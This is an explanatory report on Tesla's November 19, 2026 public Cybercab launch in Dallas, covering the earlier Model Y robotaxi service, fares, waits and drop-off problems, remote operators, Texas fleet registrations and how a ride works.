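# Tesla's Cybercab public ride launch in Dallas, November 19, 2026

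## What are Tesla's Robotaxi service and the Cybercab?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that passengers order through a phone app. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tesla, the electric-car maker run by Elon Musk, launched a service called Robotaxi in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. It began with the Model Y, an ordinary Tesla with a steering wheel and pedals. In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals, and on November 19 Dallas became the second city to get it.

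### App, service area, software and staff

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes Robotaxi as a ride-hailing service that runs on Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driving software. A rider signs in to the Robotaxi app and enters a destination within the service area, a mapped zone also called a geofence. The app then shows an estimated fare and waiting time. Once the rider confirms, Tesla sends a car, and the trip starts when the rider taps "Start Ride". Tesla's *Robotaxi* web page warns that the company may cancel the ride if the rider doesn't reach the pick-up point within seven minutes. Tesla sets the service area and can widen or shrink it as it gains or loses confidence in the software on particular streets.

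The name FSD causes confusion because Tesla also sells car owners a version that needs a driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In a driverless Robotaxi, nobody does this. Condon noted in *A Storm of Cybercabs* (2026) that the system uses cameras, while Waymo and Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox also use radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

Tesla employees called remote operators can help the cars from an office. Tesla described their work in a letter to Senator Edward Markey dated March 26, 2026 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Operators connect to a car only when the driving software or a rider requests help. The request joins a queue, and Tesla's internal software assigns it to an operator. The operator can talk to the rider, advise the car, change its path or destination, unlock the doors, reboot a system, or move the car a short way forwards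 or backwards. As what Tesla calls a last resort, the operator may drive the car directly. The operator can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. In March 2026 the operators worked in Austin and in Palo Alto, California.

Waymo, by comparison, told Senator Markey in a letter that it had never used remote driving, though it has a tool, so far used only in training, that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph. How often Tesla's operators step in is unknown. Markey's staff put that question to seven companies, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). An outsider who sees an empty driver's seat therefore learns little about how much human help the car gets.

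A supervised ride has a person in the car whose job is to intervene. In Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, that person sits in the driver's seat and uses the supervised version of FSD, because Tesla lacks the California permits to operate without a driver. In Austin, that person was at first a safety monitor, an employee who sat in the front passenger seat. An unsupervised ride has no driver or safety monitor in the car.

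### Austin with and without safety monitors

Tesla opened the Austin service on a very small scale on June 22, 2025. Bloomberg reported in *Tesla's Modest Robotaxi Rollout Staged for Retail Investors* (TTNews) that Tesla chose the first riders, mainly retail investors and social-media figures friendly to the company, and kept the cars to a narrow part of the city. Dezeen reported that the first rides cost $4.20. According to Smart Cities Dive, the cars ran from 6 a.m. to midnight with a safety monitor on every trip. Engadget reported a fleet of ten cars in *Tesla's first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025), while Fortune (2025) treated the exact number as unknown and reported only that Musk had wanted about a dozen.

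It was also unclear what the monitors could do. Many livestreams showed them gripping a handle on the right side of their seat. Engadget thought the handle might contain emergency controls, but nobody had confirmed this.

In September 2025, Tesla opened the app and its waitlist to anyone with an iPhone. Molla, in *Tesla Robotaxi waitlist now open to all*, put the Austin fleet at roughly 30 cars, still with monitors aboard. Musk had said in July that the network would be available to half the US population by the end of the year. He also said repeatedly during 2025 that unsupervised rides would start before the year ended (TTNews, 2026). Tesla missed the first forecast by a wide margin and the second by about three weeks.

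On December 14, 2025, Musk confirmed that Tesla was testing cars in Austin with nobody inside, after observers had spotted two empty Model Ys on public roads, according to Teslarati (2025), a news site that follows the company. On January 22, 2026, he announced the first Robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in the car. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said that only "a few" of the cars would be unsupervised and that their share would rise over time, as Claims Journal reported in *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (2026).

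Video from Austin showed other Teslas, with safety monitors inside, following the unsupervised cars. Electrek argued in *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin* that Tesla had merely moved the monitors to a different vehicle. Electrek is openly hostile to Musk's promises about self-driving, but The Drive (2026) also pointed to a rider's own video of the chase cars. The fleet was small. Ethan McKanna, a student at Texas A&M University, had reverse-engineered the Robotaxi app to track which cars were available. He had found 32 different Model Ys, with usually fewer than ten running at once.

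Tesla expanded the service to Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and to Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, bringing it to six cities. By early September it had more than 200 unsupervised cars across them, according to figures Condon took from Robotaxi Tracker, an independent website that estimates fleet sizes from sightings and app data. Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 14 cities. Some of Tesla's Model Ys still had monitors on board at that point, Reuters reported in an article carried by GDN Online, so the fleet was still mixed, as Elluswamy had described it in January.

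### The Cybercab

Tesla had always planned to use a purpose-built car alongside the Model Y. Musk presented that car, the Cybercab, on October 10, 2024 at a film studio near Los Angeles, where 20 prototypes drove themselves around the lot with guests aboard. He said Tesla intended to produce it before 2027. Fortune (2025) reported that four months later Tesla's chief designer, Franz von Holzhausen, told the comedian and car collector Jay Leno that Cybercabs would be "rolling around in Texas" from June 2025 as the first cars of the Austin pilot. The pilot opened with Model Ys instead, and the Cybercab reached the public more than fourteen months later.

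The case for the car is mostly about cost. A car that nobody will ever drive needs no steering wheel, pedals or side mirrors, and if most trips carry one or two people, it needs no back seat either. Tesla says that over 90% of vehicle miles are traveled with two or fewer occupants. It has aimed for an operating cost below $0.30 a mile. Musk expects the Cybercab to make up most of the Robotaxi fleet and most of Tesla's total production. *Tesla confirms Cybercab rides are only launching in Austin, TX to start* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes him as saying on an earnings call that the company would in the long run build several times more Cybercabs a year than all its other vehicles combined. He also wants private owners to be able to add their cars to the network and withdraw them when they need them.

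If a Model Y gets stuck, an employee can get in and drive it away, and a supervised service can put a driver behind the wheel from the start. Neither is possible with a Cybercab because it has no driving controls, so it can earn money only where the software, with any help from remote operators, can handle all of the driving.

Tesla built the first Cybercab at Gigafactory Texas, near Austin, in February 2026, according to BGR's *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)* (2026). Tesla dates the start of production to April, when Musk warned that the early pace "will be very slow". By September, the company had installed enough capacity to build 125,000 a year, Axios reported in *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many cars it had built.

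### The Austin launch of September 3, 2026

Tesla opened Cybercab rides with an invitation-only event in Austin. Musk did not attend, and executives spoke for only about 15 minutes, according to the Reuters report. They promised "a first-class experience at coach price" and described dynamic pricing, in which fares rise with demand, but Tesla did not say when it would start charging. By the next day, NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, was investigating how Tesla had certified the car, as Condon reported in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (2026).

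Elluswamy told the audience that the Cybercab was "open to the entire public". Anyone could request a ride, but no one was guaranteed a Cybercab. Tesla offered it only in "limited areas" of Austin, while the other five cities kept the Model Y. In those areas, Tesla's system sent a Cybercab or a Model Y depending on availability and party size, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Engadget's *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides* (2026) added that riders could not specifically request a Cybercab. A party of three needed a Model Y, and someone travelling alone might get one too.

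Tesla did not disclose how many Cybercabs it was running. The closest public figure comes from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' register of vehicles that each company may run without a driver. On August 31, the register listed 276 Tesla vehicles, including 269 Model Ys and seven Cybercabs, according to Teslarati (2026). News reports of the launch agreed that the number of Cybercabs had risen to 45, but Engadget, citing the New York Times, gave a total of 314 vehicles, while Axios and Xinhua gave 420.

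The figures differ because the register changed within a day. Reuters found 314 vehicles there earlier on Wednesday, September 2, and 420 that evening. The earlier total matches the sum of 45 Cybercabs and the 269 Model Ys listed on August 31. If those were the vehicles counted, the 106 that Tesla added later on Wednesday were all Model Ys, and the Cybercab's share of the Texas fleet fell from about one in seven to one in nine on the eve of its launch. Waymo had 988 vehicles on the same register.

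These figures count cars with permission to operate, so they are not a reliable measure of how many are in service. Engadget pointed out that some of the registered vehicles might be test cars. Robotaxi Tracker estimated that Tesla had a little over 200 unsupervised cars in Texas and Florida together, at a time when it had 420 registered in Texas alone. Part of the gap may be cars that still had monitors or that the website had missed.

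Tesla owned all the Cybercabs in Austin. At the launch, it posted a web form for businesses and individuals who might want to buy Cybercabs for commercial use or build the hubs to service them. The company gave no price or delivery date.

The number of Cybercabs on the register had grown to 319 by October 10, about seven times the figure at the launch. That count covers all of Texas, so the number carrying riders in Austin may have been lower. By October 21, seven weeks after the launch, the register listed 449 Cybercabs and 362 Model Ys that Tesla could run driverless in the state.

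## What driverless service did Tesla already run in Dallas?

Tesla had been running driverless Model Ys in Dallas for seven months when the Cybercab arrived. The service opened on April 18, 2026, together with one in Houston, and its cars carried no safety monitors from the first day. It was tiny at first, and a reporter who tried it that spring struggled to get a ride. Most of its growth seems to have come from August onwards.

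### The April 18 launch

Tesla announced the service on X with the line "Robotaxi now rolling out in Dallas & Houston." The post included maps of the two service areas and a video. No driver or front-seat monitor was visible in the video, according to The Dallas Express' *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service In Dallas* (2026). Dallas Innovates' *Tesla Launches Robotaxis in Dallas and Houston* reported that the post soon had more than 25 million views. Electrek's *Tesla launches ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston and Dallas with tiny geofences* (2026) noted that Tesla did not disclose the number of cars, the fares or whether an employee would ride along. Tesla was due to report quarterly earnings four days later, and Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* suggested that the company wanted progress to show investors.

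At first, Electrek thought the cars would probably have monitors, since most of the Austin fleet still did. Dnistran, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis Just Went Live In Dallas And Houston*, called the matter unclear even after Tesla's video. Alvarez (2026) then reported in *Tesla rolls out robotaxi service in Dallas and Houston, without safety operators* that further videos confirmed the front seats were empty. Dallas and Houston were the first cities where Tesla skipped the supervised phase, which had lasted seven months in Austin. Remote operators could still step in. With so few cars on the road, Tesla could have had someone watching each one from an office, though it hasn't said whether it did.

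Robotaxi Tracker estimated that the Dallas service area covered 31 square miles, more than the 20 or so Tesla had started with in Austin but a small fraction of the 245 it had reached there by April. The zone ran from downtown north to Northwest Highway. Audacy's *Tesla quietly launches Robotaxi service in Dallas over the weekend* (2026) listed Highland Park, the Park Cities, Uptown and "parts of downtown", while Axios, relying on Robotaxi Tracker, placed all of downtown inside it. In Houston, Tesla had chosen suburbs nearly 14 miles from the center, so the software had to handle busier streets in Dallas.

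The cars ran every day from 6 a.m. to 2 a.m., according to FOX 4's *Tesla Robotaxi launches in Dallas*. Riders needed an iPhone because the Android version of the app wasn't ready. Dallas Innovates noted that Tesla had already promised on its website to offer Cybercab rides in Dallas "in the future".

Riders' main difficulty was finding a car. Robotaxi Tracker initially showed only one Model Y in Dallas. The true number may have been higher, but riders' experience suggests not by much. Alvarez reported that some customers in the two new cities had waited more than 20 minutes before they could book.

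### What a ride cost

Alvarez also described one early Dallas ride, which covered 2.25 miles in seven minutes and cost $6.15. Waymo charged about $13.93 for the same trip, so Tesla's fare was about 56% lower. Local outlets FOX 4 and Dallas Innovates soon described Tesla as charging about half as much as its competitors. Neither gave any other trips as examples, so the claim may rest largely on this one ride.

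One ride isn't enough to establish a price level, because ride-hailing fares can change with demand and a comparison made an hour later might have come out differently. FOX 4 cited an introductory fare from Tesla's website of $3.25 plus $1.00 per mile. At that rate, a 2.25-mile trip costs $5.50, or $2.44 a mile, and the fixed charge makes up well over half of the fare. A ten-mile trip would cost $13.25, or about $1.33 a mile. A discount measured on a very short trip therefore doesn't apply to a long one unless Waymo structures its prices the same way.

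The formula gives a fare 65 cents below the one in the example, and the gap is wider in a slightly larger sample. By May 3, Robotaxi Tracker had logged 29 rides in Dallas with an average fare of $9.81 and an average length of 4.3 miles, according to The Dallas Express' *Tesla Robotaxi Fleet Gains Ground In Dallas As Texas Driverless Race Grows* (2026). Because the formula adds the same amount for every mile, applying it to the average distance should give the average fare. It gives $7.55, which is $2.26 too low. Taxes, fees or a charge for time might explain the difference, or Tesla may have changed its rates within the first two weeks. It had published no permanent price list. The sample also has no Waymo prices for the same trips, so it can't confirm or refute the 56% discount.

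In April, Waymo was the only other company carrying passengers in Dallas with nobody at the wheel. It had opened there in February to people from an interest list, and had 16 cars covering 48 square miles when Tesla arrived, according to Robotaxi Tracker. Waymo opened the service to anyone with its app on August 4, by which time it had carried nearly 150,000 riders in the city (Waymo, 2026). It was also testing driverless cars at the Dallas Love Field airport terminals, but was not yet serving travelers there. Uber and Avride, a self-driving company based in Austin, had launched a joint service in Dallas in December 2025, but their cars still had safety drivers in April. Zoox had announced a Dallas depot that spring to prepare for its own service.

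### Waits, detours and missed drop-offs

Reuters' *Tesla’s robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (May 12, 2026) describes a reporter's attempt to use the early service on a Monday afternoon to travel about five miles from Southern Methodist University to Dallas City Hall. He opened the app at 4:55 p.m. and for the next half hour saw only messages about high demand or a lack of cars nearby. After 36 minutes, the app offered a car 19 minutes away. The car avoided the expressway to downtown, spent nearly 35 minutes on surface streets, and let him out at a parking lot a 15-minute walk from City Hall. Together, these stages took about 105 minutes. When he first tried to book, Uber was showing an eight-minute wait and a 22-minute ride.

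City Hall was inside the service area on Tesla's map, but when the reporter pressed the support button, an agent told him the area was "restricted" and said, "We're still in the beta version." Two more bookings to downtown addresses also ended with a walk of about 15 minutes. On one of them, to a farmers' market, the car stopped across a freeway from the market. At least downtown, the service could not take passengers everywhere within the 31 square miles on the map.

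On another ride, the car failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway off-ramp with "do not enter" signs. Each time it went straight and circled the block to try again. The reporter described the problem to a remote attendant, and the car succeeded soon afterwards. It isn't clear whether the attendant intervened or the software made the turn on its own.

Other riders had similar trouble. OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Malfunctions on Dallas Highway, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records a Dallas car that missed a turn and then tried to pull over on a highway. The passenger felt unsafe, and a human had to step in. Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* describes a rider's video of a car that tried to drop him 2.6 miles from his destination and circled a hotel five times. Rider support took over but needed several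 minutes to steer the car to the right place. The article also quotes a post about a failed screen in a Dallas car.

Long waits are expected with only a handful of cars in a large city, and Tesla could shorten them by adding more. More cars would not prevent missed turns or drop-offs on the wrong side of a freeway, which depend on the software, the maps and the limits Tesla sets.

It is hard to say how common either problem was in Dallas, because the only evidence is the test rides and what passengers chose to post. Reuters measured waits systematically only in Austin, where a reporter checked the app eight times a day for three weeks in April. The wait exceeded 15 minutes about half the time, and no car was available on 27% of checks.

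Complaints continued in August, by then mostly about routes and drop-offs. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla 'Robotaxi' sold a 66-minute 2.3-mile ride*, described a ride taken by Reggie Overton, who calls himself a Tesla Ambassador. The app estimated 66 minutes for a 2.3-mile trip somewhere in Texas. Support blamed a bug, and the estimate briefly dropped to 16 minutes before rising to 57, but the route never changed. The agent said he couldn't reroute the car and suggested leaving a review. Overton's group got out early and called an Uber. Tesla announced a refund only after his post had spread widely.

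Lambert's other main case is a Dallas rider who posts as TexasTSLA and has owned four Teslas. On August 17, a Robotaxi left him three miles from where he had parked, and support declined to help because its working day was nearly over. He took three more rides two days later. On the second, the car missed the drop-off point and a remote operator had to finish the trip. On the third, the car passed the destination several times without stopping, until his group got out and walked. On August 21, he filmed a Robotaxi stuck in the middle of a road and wrote that he would not ride again.

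Posts like these can't show how many rides went well, but neither rider had an obvious motive to make Tesla look bad. Their accounts also match what the Reuters reporter saw in May, so the drop-off problems evidently continued past the first weeks.

### Growth up to November

The fleet grew slowly in the spring. Robotaxi Tracker had verified five cars in Dallas by May 3, up from one at the launch. Ten days later it listed 39 unsupervised Teslas, 27 of them in Austin, which left 12 for Dallas and Houston together, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Expands Unsupervised Robotaxi Service To Whole Austin Metro Area* (2026). On June 9, Tesla's entire Robotaxi fleet in the three Texas cities came to 59 vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). That figure became public only because of new regulations. It may include Austin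 cars with monitors, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier counts.

The fleet grew faster in August. Basenor's *Tesla Dallas Robotaxi Fleet Is Growing Fast* (2026) put the number of unsupervised cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston at nearly 200 by September 1, about seven times as many as three weeks before. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and has an interest in good news about the cars, but its total is close to the Robotaxi Tracker estimate that other reporters used in early September. Basenor gave no separate count for Dallas, but it described a September 8 video that showed more Model Ys, and some Cybercabs, parked at Tesla's depot in the city. The Texas register covers the whole state, so it doesn't provide a Dallas count either.

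Tesla also enlarged the service area. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's Dallas Robotaxi Zone Is Now 158% Larger Than Before* (2026) reported that on August 29 Musk reposted a map comparison showing the new Dallas zone as 158% larger than the old one. Basenor gave the new size as 81 square miles and said the zone now reached west toward Irving and deeper into downtown. The two figures are consistent, since a 158% increase from 31 square miles gives about 80.

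One later report conflicts with this. On October 27, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 still gave the Dallas area as 31 square miles in *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍* (2026). The article was about Houston, where Tesla had just expanded the zone from about 25 to 254 square miles, and it mentioned Dallas only for contrast. The Dallas figure was most likely outdated. Tesla could have shrunk the zone again, but none of the other reports mention that.

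By either figure, Tesla's service area in Dallas was now smaller than those in neighboring cities. On November 2, Tesla opened a separate service covering roughly 145 square miles in Fort Worth, the other large city in the region. It spanned all or parts of Fort Worth and six smaller places around it, including Benbrook and Haltom City, according to CultureMap Fort Worth's *Driverless Tesla Robotaxis are now cruising on Fort Worth streets* (2026).

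Tesla's Dallas cars had driven 608,130 miles without a monitor by October 18, according to the company's first Robotaxi safety report, as cited in IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Only Austin had a higher total, and Houston, which had opened on the same day as Dallas, had nearly 226,000 miles.

The Dallas total averages about 3,300 miles a day over the six months since the launch. The five cars running in early May could not have driven that much, since each would have had to cover about 660 miles a day in city traffic. Most of the miles must have come later, when Tesla had more cars. The company-wide figures support this. In July, Tesla reported 380,000 unsupervised miles for all its cities combined, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Three months later, the total for Dallas alone was 60% higher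 than that.

Tesla hasn't said how many passengers those miles represent. The cars probably gave fewer than 141,000 rides. That estimate assumes that trips still averaged the 4.3 miles Robotaxi Tracker logged in the spring and that the cars never drove empty, but they drive empty to each pick-up, and trips may have become longer as the zone grew. Waymo had carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas by early August, before it opened to everyone.

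Tesla's last change to the service before the Cybercab arrived was to extend its hours. Its Model Ys ran around the clock in Dallas from November 11, IT之家 reported. If the hours until then were still those of April, this added the four hours between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m. Basenor gave a closing time of 10 p.m. in September, which would make the extension longer, but the local reports from the launch agree on 2 a.m. Kothari reported in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that the Cybercab joined the Model Ys, which were still serving the city, on November 19.

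## What did Tesla open in Dallas on November 19, 2026, and how large is it?

On November 19, 2026, Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Dallas, announcing, "Cybercab has arrived in your city." Tesla did not say how many cars were in service, where in Dallas they run, during which hours, or at what price. The fleet at launch was probably between a few dozen and a few hundred cars, based on a sighting of more than 50 Cybercabs in the city a few days earlier and a state register that listed 773 for all of Texas.

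### The weeks before the launch

In April, Tesla promised only that the Cybercab would come to Dallas "in the future". By October 13, Ashok Elluswamy was saying it would come "soon", according to CultureMap Dallas' *Tesla’s driverless Cybercabs are preparing to hit the roads in Dallas* (2026). A day later, a Tesla social-media account announced that more than 300 Cybercabs were in service in Austin and that Dallas was next, according to 界面新闻's *特斯拉Cybercab将在美国得州达拉斯投入运营* (2026). On Tesla's third-quarter earnings call, also in October, Elluswamy said the Dallas service would start in November.

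The cars were already in the city by then. *Those Gold Teslas in Dallas Could Be a Sign of What's Next*, from the East Texas radio station K-Fox 95.5, mentioned sightings in October and noted that Tesla had announced no launch date. On November 14, Sawyer Merritt, who posts Tesla news on X, shared another user's report of more than 50 Cybercabs in Dallas, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Cybercab Launch in Dallas Looks Days Away as 50+ Units Arrive* (2026) covered the post. IT之家 described a video from about the same time that showed more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas parking lot and a car transporter nearby carrying more vehicles. The two reports probably come from the same footage, so they shouldn't count as independent sightings.

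Some of the cars appeared to carry hardware for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX. Tesla had not confirmed the hardware or explained its purpose, but a satellite link could help remote operators reach a stuck car where the mobile network is weak.

On the afternoon of November 17, Tesla added 200 Cybercabs to the Texas register but still hadn't announced a launch date. IT之家 reported shortly before 1 a.m. Dallas time on November 19 that the date was unknown. By about noon, Kothari was reporting that riders in Dallas could order the car through the Robotaxi app. Tesla had met Elluswamy's November target, which proved more accurate than Musk's forecasts for 2025.

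### Where and when the Cybercab runs, and what it costs

The Cybercab joined a Model Y service in Dallas that covered about 80 square miles after its August expansion. Tesla published no separate map for the Cybercab, and its zone may be smaller than the Model Y's. When the Cybercab started in Austin in September, Tesla kept it to "limited areas" of the city, although the Model Y was serving a much larger zone. Tesla also has reason to be more careful with the Cybercab because it has no controls, so an employee can't get in and drive a stranded one away. The Cybercab's Dallas zone is unlikely to be larger than the Model Y's, because Tesla would then be sending it onto streets where it didn't yet offer the Model Y, which has controls.

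Tesla also hasn't said whether the Cybercab runs all night. Its Model Ys began running around the clock in Dallas on November 11, eight days before the launch, and Tesla may have extended their hours with the Cybercab in mind.

No Cybercab fare for Dallas is public either, so it can't be compared with the Model Y fare. At the Austin launch, Tesla had not said when it would start charging for Cybercab rides. 24/7 Wall St. expected the Dallas cars to carry paying riders but gave no price. It called them the first Cybercabs to do so and did not mention the service already running in Austin.

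Tesla will most likely charge the same price for both cars. If the app assigns cars to riders in Dallas, as it did in Austin, a lower Cybercab fare would mean that two people making the same trip paid different amounts depending on which car was free. Tesla could still pass on savings from the cheaper Cybercab by lowering all fares.

Tesla announced no weather or airport limits specific to the Dallas Cybercab, and it has not said whether the car serves Love Field or Dallas Fort Worth International Airport. The lack of announced limits is only weak evidence that the car goes everywhere. In May, the Model Y would not go as far as City Hall, although City Hall was on its service area map. For now, riders can find out whether a Cybercab trip is possible by entering the destination in the app and seeing whether a Cybercab comes.

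The Dallas service opened to iPhone users only, but Engadget reported that the Robotaxi app also worked on Android phones by September, so more people could request a car in November than in April.

### What the Texas register counts

The Texas register has the most precise fleet numbers. IT之家 reported the mid-November figures, and *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) gives the total after Tesla's next large addition.

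| Date in 2026 | Cybercabs | Model Ys | Tesla total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 21 | 449 | 362 | 811 |
| November 17, before the new batch | 573 | 733 | 1,306 |
| November 17, after the new batch | 773 | 734 | 1,507 |
| November 26 | 1,107 | not reported | not reported |

The number of Cybercabs had been 573 since late October. On November 17, Tesla added 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y, bringing the Cybercab's share of its Texas fleet back above half. The share had been about 55% on October 21 but fell as Tesla registered more Model Ys. On November 26, Tesla added another 285 Cybercabs, the most in one day. Those two batches bring the total to 1,058, so Tesla must have registered 49 more in between.

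The 200 cars Tesla registered on November 17, two days before the launch, may not all be in Dallas, because the register covers the whole state and doesn't record where a car operates. By mid-November Tesla was running Robotaxis in five Texas cities. It had opened in Fort Worth on November 2 and in San Antonio on November 9, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Tesla officially rolls out Robotaxi service in San Antonio* (2026). Tesla offered the public only the Model Y in those two cities and Houston, but it could have sent Cybercabs there for testing, as it had parked some in Dallas long before the launch. It could also have added some of the new cars to its Austin fleet.

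The timing of the other additions also weakens the link. The larger batch of November 26 came a week after the Dallas launch, when Tesla was not opening the Cybercab in any new Texas city. Before the launch, the number of Cybercabs had not changed for about three weeks, although Tesla was already gathering them in Dallas. Tesla seems to register cars in bulk at its own convenience, and outsiders can infer little from the dates about where the cars will go.

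Hale points out that Texas lets Tesla keep its own list of driverless vehicles, so a listed car is one Tesla wants to be able to use, but it may not be carrying passengers.

Rider sightings give a rough idea of how many Cybercabs had been active somewhere in Texas. By late November, riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 registered cars, or 47%. That share probably understates how much of the fleet was in use, because the 285 newest cars had been on the register for only three days when Hale's article appeared. If riders had not yet seen any of those, they had logged 63% of the rest. Riders will also have missed some working cars, particularly in Dallas, where they had little more than a week to record them. However, some of the 518 may have appeared once and then gone back to a depot. Most of the 518 were probably in Austin, where the service had started eleven weeks earlier.

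### How many Cybercabs could be in Dallas?

Only the sighting of more than 50 cars is specific to Dallas. It is a reasonable lower estimate of the fleet Tesla had on hand, but not of the number that carried passengers on the first day. When Tesla opened its Model Y service in the city in April, outside trackers could see only one car, and Tesla could have held back most of the Cybercabs too.

On launch day, 773 Cybercabs were registered. If the roughly 300 that Tesla announced in Austin in October were all still there, at most about 470 were left for Dallas. The same subtraction gives about 800 for November 26. Both figures are almost certainly too high, because they assume that Austin received no more Cybercabs after mid-October and that Tesla sent every other registered car to Dallas, with none in testing or storage.

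Tesla's Austin figure is hard to interpret. The register listed 319 Cybercabs on October 10, and four days later Tesla announced that more than 300 were in service. Either Tesla was using nearly every Cybercab it had registered, or it was counting registered cars as cars in service. If it was counting registered cars, Austin had fewer working Cybercabs than Tesla claimed, and the upper limit for Dallas is somewhat higher.

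Two rough calculations each give about 200 cars in Dallas. One assumes that the November 17 batch is the Dallas fleet. The other subtracts the 300 Austin cars from the 518 that riders had logged across Texas, which leaves 218. But nobody outside Tesla has confirmed where the November batch went, and the subtraction works only if riders had logged all the Austin cars and nearly all the Dallas ones. The two results could easily agree by coincidence. The evidence is consistent with about 50 to 470 cars at launch, and the lower half of that range seems more likely.

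Even 50 Cybercabs would be a large addition compared with the five Model Ys that Robotaxi Tracker had verified in the city in the spring. Spread over 80 square miles, 50 cars would average about 0.6 per square mile. A fleet of 200 would average 2.5, and waits should be much shorter if Tesla keeps most of the cars running. Tesla hasn't published waiting times that would show whether the fleet is closer to 50 or 200.

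### Tesla and Waymo on the same register

The November 17 batch also put Tesla ahead of Waymo in Texas, with 1,507 registered vehicles to Waymo's 1,321 (874 Jaguar I-PACEs and 447 of its newer Ojai vehicles). Tesla had first passed Waymo on November 10, but Waymo then regained the lead and was 15 vehicles ahead before the new batch. Since September 2, Tesla's total had grown to about three and a half times its earlier size, while Waymo's had risen by a third.

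This comparison is weak evidence of which company can carry more people, because just over half of Tesla's registered vehicles were Cybercabs, which take at most two passengers. The register also doesn't show how many vehicles either company had on the road. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* reports that Robotaxi Tracker counted just over 1,300 Tesla vehicles in early December, including the Cybercabs. That count covers Tesla's service in every state, yet it is smaller than the Texas registrations alone. Both companies' registration figures are statewide, so they don't show which had more cars in Dallas.

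The fleet was still tiny compared with Tesla's plans. Musk has spoken of two million Cybercabs in the United States, a number Kothari is skeptical of given the company's record. Between the eve of the Austin launch and November 26, the register gained an average of about 12 Cybercabs a day. The factory capacity that Axios reported in September comes to about 340 a day. Tesla may have been building far fewer cars than the factory could produce, or keeping many of them off the Texas list, but the register doesn't show which.

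### Since the launch

On December 2, Tesla said its Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis had together driven more than ten million autonomous miles. Kothari noted that Tesla did not make clear whether this included supervised driving or testing before paid rides began. Tesla gave no separate total for the Cybercab, so the car's mileage in Dallas can't be worked out from this figure. Tesla also extended its Austin service area to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park.

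Tesla had already opened private Cybercab sales to selected customers on November 13, at $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Klender (2026) in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*. But Musk said on December 3 that Tesla would sell only "a few" that month because the software was unfinished, Levin reported in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*.

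As of early December, Austin and Dallas were the only cities with public Cybercab rides. Miami is due to become the third on December 10, and the first outside Texas. Tesla's Robotaxi account posted a picture of a Cybercab with the words "Cybercab Miami" and the caption "12/10". Schock (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab*, found no fuller official announcement and treated the date as a hint, while Kothari reported it as the start of service.

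Miami has had Model Y robotaxis since July, so the Cybercab would arrive there about five months after them. The gap was seven months in Dallas and more than fourteen in Austin.

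## How does a Cybercab ride work, and how does it differ from a Model Y ride?

Riders book the Cybercab and the Model Y through the same app, and FSD drives both cars. The Cybercab carries two passengers, while the Model Y carries three. The Cybercab opens and closes its own doors, and it has no steering wheel for someone to drive it away with if it gets stuck. Tesla bars children under 13 from the Cybercab, but an eight-year-old can ride in a Model Y with an adult. Dallas riders probably can't choose which car they get.

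### From booking to drop-off

Tesla's *Rider Guide* (2026) gives the fullest description of a Cybercab trip. It is dated September 4, the day after the Austin launch, and is written for all of North America, so the procedure in Dallas should be the same unless Tesla has changed it since.

Riders book a Cybercab the same way they book a Model Y. According to Tesla's *Get Started With Robotaxi*, they can still change the destination while the car is on its way.

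Cybercabs are all gold, so riders identify theirs by its license plate, which is shown in the app, and its front lightbar, which glows in a color the app assigns to that ride. The rear lightbar glows red.

After the car parks, its hazard lights flash. When the car detects the phone of the person who booked, the nearer door swings out and up. The door stays shut if the car senses something in its way, but the rider can hold down a button beside the door to open it anyway.

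The rider can take either seat, and the door closes after the rider buckles up. Once everyone is buckled in and the doors and trunk are shut, the rider touches "Start Ride" on the car's screen. In a Model Y, the rider opens and closes the door by hand and taps the same button in the phone app, according to Tesla's general instructions for the service.

Tesla requires riders to sit upright with their feet flat on the floor and the seat back reclined by less than 35 degrees. The car may pull over or cancel the ride if it detects that someone is wearing a seat belt incorrectly. The two seats slide forward and back together, so riders can't adjust their legroom separately.

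During the trip, the screen shows the car's progress and offers music, games and climate controls. Riders can't switch the climate system off completely, because the car may need the airflow to keep its view clear. The windows open only partway. Tesla saves climate and media settings in the rider's profile for the next trip. If riders log in to a streaming service, Tesla removes that data from the car when the trip ends.

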